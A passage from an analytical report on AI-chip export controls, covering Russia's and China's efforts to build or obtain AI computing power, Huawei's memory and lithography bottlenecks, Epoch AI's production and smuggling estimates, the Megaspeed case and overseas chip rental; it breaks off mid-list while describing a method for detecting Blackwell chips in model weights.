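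Russia is even further behind in equipment. In 2024 Russian engineers and a Belarusian company finished a lithography machine for 350-nanometre circuits, which leading chipmakers were producing in the mid-1990s. Such machines can help make simple chips for weapons and cars, but not AI chips.

Russian buyers have therefore turned to intermediaries in countries such as China, Turkey and the UAE. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 advanced Dell servers to Russia between April and August of that year, for about $300 million. That model holds eight AI chips:

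1,111 × 8 = 8,888 chips

This is a large number for universities and banks, but leading American developers were already building clusters of 100,000. German Gref, head of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, which develops Russia's GigaChat models, said in 2023 that graphics processors were the hardest hardware to replace.

Russian companies have also saved computing power by building on open-weight models from abroad. T-Bank based its models on Alibaba's Qwen, and the internet company Yandex started training one of its main 2025 models from Qwen's parameters instead of from scratch.

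Russia's total AI computing power in 2026 is uncertain because the government publishes no full count and buyers who evade sanctions have good reason to hide what they have. Russia can clearly run and adapt capable models, but there is no sign that it can make AI chips in quantity. The remote access rule now also limits what computing power Russian companies can rent abroad.

### Conditions for catching up

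Five conditions help explain why these efforts turned out so differently. The last column applies them to China's attempt to replace American AI chips.

| Condition | Soviet mainframes | India's PARAM | TaihuLight | Russia since 2022 | China's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already near the frontier | No | In computer design, not chips | In chip design | No | In chip design, not equipment |
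| A few machines are enough | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Access to chipmaking equipment | Partial, often illegal | Not needed | Yes | Very limited | Mainly older types |
| Large, competitive home market | Large, not competitive | No | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Suppliers divided | Sometimes | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Not on the best equipment |

China's strongest advantage over the Soviet Union is its home market. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance compete for customers, and will complain or change supplier if a chip doesn't work. Chinese companies have also been good at spreading and improving foreign technology. According to the RAND study *Selling the Russians the Rope*, how well a country does this is the most important long-run test of a technology transfer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives the examples of solar cells and electric-car batteries. China now supplies about 80% of the world's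 solar cell exports and makes about 80% of its electric-car batteries.

China is also nearer the frontier than the Soviet Union was, at least in design. Huawei's AI chips trail Nvidia's H200, but China is much further behind in lithography. In *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, published in early 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS wrote that the scanners of China's leading maker were more than 15 years behind Dutch and Japanese ones in the chips they could produce.

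Few suppliers make this equipment, and so far they have mostly acted together. Dutch and Japanese companies had more than 99% of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, and both governments agreed in January 2023 to join the American controls. According to CSIS, China would probably have needed decades to replace the banned American equipment on its own, but only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. China has no willing supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines, whereas India needed only one willing supplier of processors.

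This unity may not last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* notes that the Soviet bloc never accounted for more than 10% of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The allies also have no equivalent of CoCom to make their rules start on the same day. Chinese companies used the delay between the American announcement and the allies' rules to stockpile machines for less advanced lithography, and those machines still work even if allies stop selling new ones.

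Volume is the condition that most clearly separates AI chips from TaihuLight. That machine needed about 41,000 processors, once. The two million H200s that Nvidia expected Chinese customers to want in 2026 would fill nearly 50 such machines. The difference matters most when a factory has a low yield, meaning that few of its chips work. Suppose each silicon wafer holds 60 large chips and only 20% of them work, which leaves 12:

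40,960 ÷ 12 ≈ 3,400 wafers

2,000,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 167,000 wafers

A government that wants one prestigious supercomputer can accept that waste, because 3,400 wafers are a small order for a large factory. The second order would require about 14,000 wafers a month for a year, plus high-bandwidth memory for each chip. China can fill it only with many more machines or a much higher yield from those it has.

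## Whether controls hold back or speed up a state's own chip industry

Americans disagree about whether export controls keep China from making AI chips by the million or push it to do so sooner.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the controls help his Chinese rivals. In May 2026 he said in an interview that Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. In remarks prepared for Congress on 1 December, he argued that the restrictions gave Huawei a protected home market where it could develop products before selling them abroad. IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'* reports that he compared the danger to what happened in 5G mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip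 blunder*, also argues that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers.

McGuire takes the opposite view in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. He worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. He argues that controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many good chips China can make, so American chips would fill a gap that Huawei cannot. Writing just after President Trump approved H200 sales in December 2025, he estimated that until 2028 or 2029, China could not make as much computing power in a year as three million H200s would give it. Leading senators of both parties share his conclusion. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said the door on advanced chips going to China "must be slammed shut" (Hendrix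 (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

If Huang is right, Chinese chipmakers should sell many more chips, approach Nvidia's quality and start to win customers abroad, and selling American chips to China would slow them down. If McGuire is right, Chinese chips should stay scarce and expensive, and American chips would add to China's supply without taking sales from Huawei.

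Both views could be partly right, because they focus on different controls. Banning sales of Nvidia chips to China increases demand for Chinese chips, while banning sales of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many chips Chinese factories can supply.

### Sales and market share

Chinese chipmakers are selling more. The research company IDC counted about two million AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, or 34%, and Huawei 572,000, or 28%. Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together supplied another 19%.

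Nvidia's 34% share of China's data-centre AI chip market is hard to interpret because Huang told investors in 2025 that the company's share had fallen from 95% to zero. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. The figure may include weaker chips that need no licence, or smuggled ones.

Nvidia's shipments were 44% lower than a year earlier, which means that in the first half of 2025 it had shipped about

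678,000 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 1,211,000 chips

Nvidia's shipments fell by about 533,000, while Huawei's rose by less than 272,000 from a little over 300,000. Smaller Chinese companies made up part of the difference. These counts don't show whether China gained or lost computing power, because many of the Nvidia chips that were no longer shipped were probably H20s, which calculate more slowly than Huawei's chips but have faster memory than most of them.

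The companies' revenues are also growing rapidly. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, Tom's Hardware reports. The contract chipmaker SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and its net profit more than doubled (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Two younger AI chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, each had quarterly revenue of about 1.5 billion yuan, several times more than a year earlier. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to have 86% of the home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»*.

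American controls did not cause all of this growth. Beijing itself told companies to avoid Nvidia's chips. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* reports that third-quarter revenue at CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was seven times higher than a year earlier, but that its chief executive put this down partly to a memory shortage that has raised prices since 2025. State funding also began before Washington restricted AI chips. China set up its first two national chip funds in 2014 and 2019, and launched a third, worth $47 billion, in May 2024.

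The best evidence that the controls increased effort is Huawei's spending on factories since it lost access to TSMC in 2020. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research company SemiAnalysis, reports that by 2024 Huawei was spending $7.3 billion a year on chipmaking equipment and had gone from buying almost none to being the world's fourth-largest buyer in two years. Huawei would have had little reason to build its own factories if it could still order from TSMC.

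### How much computing power Huawei produces

A growing share of the Chinese market can still be a small amount of computing power. The research group Epoch AI compared Huawei's output with Nvidia's in a 2026 study. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million chips. To allow for differences in power, it converts both figures into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated performance. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million:

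880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does much less. An average Huawei chip is equal to

880,000 ÷ 1,500,000 ≈ 0.6 of an H100

and an average Nvidia chip to

23,000,000 ÷ 5,900,000 ≈ 3.9 H100s

which is more than six times as much.

Epoch AI built up its estimate for Huawei from the memory available for each kind of chip.

| Chip | Memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
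|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Only 16% of these chips use Chinese HBM, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't count on getting again. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's.

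The amount of smuggled memory is the least certain figure. Epoch AI inferred it from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, using an assumed price, and calls the estimate highly speculative. But few of the chips depend on smuggled memory, and even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei, the company would reach only 6% of Nvidia's output.

The H100-equivalent measures rated calculating speed, so it leaves out memory and software. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, where its chips with Chinese HBM alone would supply 1.4% as much as Nvidia's chips. Software probably widens the real gap, because Nvidia's is more mature and makes fuller use of its chips. McGuire cites an estimate by DeepSeek's researchers that the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100 in practice.

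The study also leaves out China's other chipmakers. In IDC's figures the four largest of them shipped about two-thirds as many chips as Huawei. If their chips were as powerful as Huawei's, the five companies together would produce

3.8% × 47 ÷ 28 ≈ 6.4%

of Nvidia's computing power. But the United States also has other suppliers, including AMD and Google, so adding the smaller companies on both sides would not bring China close.

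Earlier forecasts had mixed success. McGuire predicted that Huawei would make one to two million chips in 2026 and reach at most about 4% of Nvidia's computing power, which fits Epoch AI's estimate well. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that without more foreign HBM, Huawei would not make even one million. But it shipped 572,000 in the first six months, partly because its main new product used a slower type of memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models or for serving many users.

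### Why memory is the bottleneck

A memory maker builds HBM by thinning ordinary memory dies, stacking eight or more of them and connecting them with thousands of vertical wires. One bad die or connection can ruin the stack. Each of Huawei's 910C chips needs eight stacks, so a shortage of HBM stops production even when Huawei has plenty of finished logic dies.

Huawei postponed the shortage by stockpiling. Washington announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from the 31st. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China in that month alone. China's total stock reached about 13 million, enough for

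13,000,000 ÷ 8 ≈ 1.6 million chips

Epoch AI expects China's stock of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to run out in 2026. Chinese officials evidently anticipated the shortage. In trade talks in 2025, they asked Washington to loosen its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or TSMC's services.

Chinese production of HBM is only starting. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for at least 250,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. Even that may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Another possible source is a group of memory factories that Huawei allegedly runs with the state-controlled company SwaySure. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026)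 reports that Huawei denies this.

CXMT also has a commercial reason to be slow to make HBM. Ordinary memory is scarce and expensive, so CXMT gives up easy sales when it moves wafers to HBM. Beijing can press CXMT to put AI chips first, but then Chinese makers of phones and computers would have less memory.

Huawei designed the 950PR around the shortage. An AI model answers a question in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little movement of data. Then it writes the answer piece by piece, and has to read its parameters from memory again for every piece. The 950PR's memory delivers 1,600 gigabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C's, so Huawei recommends it for the first stage. The 950DT has the same logic dies and delivers 4,000. Suppose a model must read 40 gigabytes for each word it writes for a single user:

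1,600 ÷ 40 = 40 words a second

4,000 ÷ 40 = 100 words a second

Using both chips lets Huawei save its HBM for the work that needs it. But a buyer then needs two kinds of chip, and the 950PR is a poor substitute for an H200, whose memory delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second.

Scarcity has raised the price of Huawei's 950DT. In September 2026 a report on the Russian business site Inc. put the recent rise at 60%. By December the shortage of HBM had pushed the price above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, according to a Reuters report that Inc. cites. At the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed, a buyer got as much memory speed per dollar as from Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000. At the new price the buyer pays nearly twice as much as a B300 buyer for the same memory speed and about six times as much for the same calculating speed.

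### SMIC, transistor density and lithography

SMIC makes most of Huawei's logic dies and could make more. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They calculated that SMIC could supply dies for more than five million 910Cs in 2026 if HBM were unlimited. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC is aiming for 100,000 wafers a month. Hua Hong, a rival that used to make only simpler chips, is also moving into advanced production under government pressure, according to TrendForce.

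These estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's lower figures for finished chips, because a logic die needs memory to become an AI chip. They also suggest that Huawei's output could rise quickly if CXMT solves its problems with HBM.

Improving chips is harder than making more of them. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips fits 224 million. TSMC prints the finest layers with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC has only older machines, whose light has a longer wavelength, so it must print a fine pattern in several passes. Each pass takes time and adds a chance of error.

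Errors matter more on large dies, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's phone chips work. Each has an area of 137 square millimetres. With the same density of defects, the share of working dies at 800 square millimetres, close to the largest size a machine can print, would be

0.7^(800 ÷ 137) ≈ 12%

This probably explains why Huawei reduced its logic dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950. On the same assumptions, the share of dies that work would roughly double, from 18% to 35%. However, the 950 calculates more slowly than the chip it replaces. The 910C also used many dies made by TSMC, which had sold Huawei more than 2.9 million through an intermediary in violation of the controls. Huawei could not repeat this.

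China is trying to build its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted the prototype to make working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines to help SMIC before 2030 and assumes that until then TSMC's transistors will stay about twice as dense as SMIC's.

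### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack, and Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to link up to 8,192. At 4-bit precision each 950 performs 2 quadrillion operations a second and each of Nvidia's B300s 13.5 quadrillion, so a full SuperPoD is equal to

8,192 × 2 ÷ 13.5 ≈ 1,214 B300s

or about 17 Nvidia racks. Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 systems of various kinds to over 370 customers, Reporter.gr says. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

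Systems like the SuperPoD use far more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work, but China generates plenty of it, so the tradeoff is reasonable there. They are also harder to program. All 72 chips in an Nvidia rack can send data at full speed at once, but data between distant chips in a SuperPoD must pass through shared links that can become congested. Programmers therefore have to keep related work on neighbouring chips.

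Good networking can get more performance out of Huawei's chips, but it does not increase their supply. Epoch AI estimates roughly a million Ascend 950s in 2026, enough for about 130 full SuperPoDs.

The shortage has also delayed the foreign expansion that Huang predicts. In September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the company had too little capacity "to even satisfy the demand in China" and no plans for full expansion abroad (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Xu's statement is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim in May that China had all the chips it needed. Huawei sells limited numbers of AI chips in a few countries and has explored sales in Malaysia and Egypt.

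### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get HBM only from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker, in the years to 2028. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. In its projection, Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it.

On these assumptions Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The reason for the gap would change in the meantime. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and its chips do 2.7 times as much calculation for each gigabyte:

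73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in HBM shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in calculation per gigabyte grows to 9 times:

11 × 9 ≈ 100

McGuire's argument about memory will therefore weaken with time, while the limits on lithography will matter more. Smuggling memory would help Huawei but not close its gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its Chinese suppliers provided in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

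The group also describes an optimistic case for 2030, in which China devotes 18 times as many wafers to HBM as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is only 12–18% of Nvidia's likely output in 2028, but between half and four-fifths of its output in 2026. China would be perhaps five years behind, and could use its own chips to do much of what American companies can do now.

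Some of the assumptions are already out of date. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Nvidia's Rubin does perform 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, against 1 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950. But in September Huawei moved the release of its next chip, the 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year. The 960DT would perform 2 quadrillion operations a second, which would cut the gap to about nine times. It would also match the H200's calculating speed and have twice its memory speed, at least nine months before McGuire thought Huawei could make such a chip. Whether Huawei can make many of them depends, again, on HBM.

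For the longer term, Huawei is relying on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks two or more layers of logic instead of shrinking the transistors. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens the distance some signals travel. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. It plans the first folded Ascend chip for 2030 and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. That density is two or three generations beyond what SMIC can print in a single layer.

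Folding a large AI chip is much harder than folding a phone chip. Both dies must work, so in Epoch AI's example about half the phone-chip stacks would be good:

0.7 × 0.7 = 49%

With 800-square-millimetre dies, only 1–2% would be. A stack of AI chips also produces far more heat. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser dies in 2028, two years before Huawei.

Still, LogicFolding shows how controls can direct research. Most of the machines that bond dies together are not under export control, and China has decades of experience in packaging chips. Besi, a Dutch company that makes such machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Huawei is investing in a technique it might have left to others if it could buy extreme ultraviolet machines.

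### What economists have measured

Patent data give little sign that controls make Chinese companies more inventive. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares patent applications before and after American restrictions, in fields the restrictions covered and fields they did not. In the restricted fields, American applicants filed 12–40% fewer patents in China than the comparison would predict, while Chinese and other foreign applicants did not cut their filings there significantly. But Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because those that mainly served the American market had less reason to innovate once that market shrank.

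Patent counts are a rough measure because they weigh a minor improvement the same as a major invention, and companies may keep their best manufacturing methods secret. They also reveal little about where ideas came from. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to trace China's dependence on American science relied on patents that make up only 1% of the Chinese total. It instead matches scientific phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents with research papers from around the world.

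On the American side, Huang argues that the controls have cost Nvidia a $50 billion market. The restriction on the H20 alone was expected to cut Nvidia's sales by about $8 billion in one quarter of 2025. A broader study, *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2024), covers American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover, and did not replace them with new partners at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

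Lower sales could leave American companies with less money for research. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites two studies from the think tank CSIS. One warns that Chinese buyers will redesign their products to avoid American parts, which would reduce research funding. The other looked for harm to innovation at 30 companies and found none. Nvidia has had so many orders elsewhere that it could hardly have made many more chips for China. An equipment maker with few other customers would have more trouble replacing a lost Chinese buyer.

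### Whether American sales would hold Huawei back

The evidence supports Huang on effort and market share. Chinese companies have spent more on chips, won customers from Nvidia and tried techniques they would otherwise have had less reason to develop. But the evidence supports McGuire on total computing power. China has less than it would if its companies could buy freely, and Huawei's extra output is far too small to replace what they cannot buy. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 alone equaled about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year.

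Whether Huawei itself would make more chips without the controls is less clear. To reach their figure of more than five million, Patel and colleagues assume that Huawei could get all the HBM it wanted while Nvidia's best chips stayed out of China. If Washington lifted every control, Huawei could buy better equipment and memory, but it would have to compete with Nvidia for customers. Huawei had only a small share of the market before the controls, when it had free access to TSMC. It would therefore do best if Washington kept its limits on chips and dropped those on equipment and HBM.

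Since Huawei still can't meet demand after raising its price by 60%, McGuire is probably right that American sales in 2026 mainly add to China's computing power. His view that China was refusing the H20 mainly to get a better chip is less convincing, because Beijing also kept out most of the H200s that Washington later offered. Chinese officials apparently agree with Huang that imports would weaken their own industry in the long run.

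Software is the main reason to think export controls may speed up China's chip industry. As long as developers can get Nvidia's chips, they have little reason to adapt their programs to Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software tools are years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete the training, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The more often developers have to use Huawei's chips, the more faults they find and the faster Huawei can fix them. In late November 2026, DeepSeek released an update to its computing software with improvements for Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip.

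If CXMT's expansion goes to plan, Huawei may have many more chips to sell from around 2028, and each American chip sold to China would be more likely to replace a Chinese one. American sales would then do more to hold Huawei back and less to increase China's total computing power. Until then, Chinese developers' computing power will depend largely on how many foreign chips they can buy, rent or smuggle.

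## How much foreign computing power still reaches China

Since 2022 Chinese developers have got American computing power by buying chips before Washington banned them, buying weaker ones that the rules still allowed, acquiring smuggled chips and renting chips in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rental provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips a further fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If that is right, nearly half of China's AI computing power comes from chips that Chinese companies could not have bought openly.

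### Legal purchases

Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100 until October 2022, and the A800 and H800 until a year later. Those chips still work, and Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance apparently hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. But the oldest ones fall further behind new chips each year. An A100 calculates about a third as fast as an H100 and a seventh as fast as a B200.

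The H20 was the main legal import after that. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth between its introduction in 2024 and the ban of April 2025, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts as about 220,000 H100-equivalents. Since each H20 has 15% of an H100's rated performance, the number of chips was roughly

220,000 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 1.5 million

The H100-equivalent leaves out the H20's fast memory, so for running trained models these chips are worth far more than 220,000 H100s.

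Legal sales of the H200 in 2026 have added little so far, because most of the chips are still in Hong Kong.

### How Epoch AI estimated diversion

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly what the American developer xAI had at the time. The 90% confidence range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

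A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then find a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the flow at both ends. To measure what leaves the supply chain, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then assumed that somewhere between 10% and 80% of diversion comes to light, with a median of 25%. If every allegation were true and exactly a quarter of cases had surfaced, the total would be

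282,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 1.1 million

Epoch AI's median from this method is only 530,000, partly because it allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips arrive in China by multiplying the likely number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This method gives a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch AI ran both calculations many times with different random inputs and averaged the results. A few very high outcomes pull the averages up, so the combined median is close to the higher of the two figures.

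Epoch AI's estimate of how much computing power is diverted to China depends most on the share of diversion that is detected, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI guessed that share partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The estimate also depends on two cases, which make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a company in Southeast Asia. The prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of the servers went to China, but they specify only $510 million worth that did. Supermicro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company.

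At the top of Epoch AI's range, most of the AI computing power inside China would be contraband. Its figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up these shares of the total:

- low estimate: 0.29 ÷ (1.2 + 0.29) ≈ 19%
- median: 0.66 ÷ (1.2 + 0.66) ≈ 35%
- high estimate: 1.6 ÷ (1.2 + 1.6) ≈ 57%

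Earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. But this agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS.

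Epoch AI found in September 2026 that trade statistics were consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

By comparison, investigators can trace only a tiny amount of hardware chip by chip. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that studies illicit networks, found records of 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and institutes bought for $1.7 million in about six months. It also found shipments worth $13.4 million that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over three years. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the flow.

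Customs officers catch little of the smuggled hardware. They seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). If each server held eight chips, the two seizures stopped about 800. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 smuggled chips.

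### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Megaspeed rented out chips in Southeast Asia and was also one of the region's largest buyers. It imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to a Bloomberg count in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's finding that these imports contained at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia's own inspections accounted for about 86,000:

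136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 chips

Nobody has shown publicly where the other 50,000 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

In a newer and much larger allegation, The Information reported that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion into China, according to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*. Reuters could not verify the report. Those chips were mostly H100s and H200s, while the chips Epoch AI counted as missing were mostly newer Blackwells, so the two reports may describe different chips. If they do, Epoch AI's median is probably too low.

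The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation but has announced no charges. BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it complies with American export controls and has hired a US law firm to count its chips.

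By then the case had become a political scandal, after news broke of a relationship between Jensen Huang and a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the suspicion groundless, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had long denied that smugglers were getting the company's best chips into China. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). He said Nvidia had found no proof of allegations that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but acknowledged that some of Nvidia's inspections had been blocked (The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026)).

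Three days before the hearing, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte had confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was one it had legally shipped to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the customer had signed an agreement not to resell to restricted destinations.

### Overseas rental

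Smuggling chips can lead to prison, but renting the same chips abroad seemed legal until November 2026. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that BIS now maintains its rules have prohibited such rentals since October 2023, and predicts that this will surprise many of the companies involved.

Chinese companies have acted as if renting computing power abroad were allowed. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips. It also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity on contracts of five to seven years.

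Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so the total is hard to estimate. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, sets an upper limit by subtracting capacity that Chinese companies could not have rented. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services leaves 16 million, and subtracting what leading American AI developers use leaves 11 million. Further deductions leave about 9 million available to ordinary customers, and Chinese companies surely rented far less than that. Known deals total about 670,000, which King thinks is close to the true figure if the reports of them are accurate.

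ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, gives a later and higher figure of roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Much of this capacity is new. Data centres in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October, and ChinaTalk believes their tenants are Chinese. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI has linked to Chinese tenants.

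ChinaTalk calculates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's total computing power but a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models. They tend to be in larger clusters than Chinese-made chips, which makes them more useful for such training.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

A study published on 12 November 2026 gives evidence that leading Chinese developers use chips they are not allowed to buy. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, examined the weights of Chinese open-weight models. *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* (Mahadik, 2026) reports that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group contain patterns that match Blackwell chips.

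The method relies on the way a developer prepares a model for training:

1. Software fills the model with random numbers, which it generates from a single starting value.
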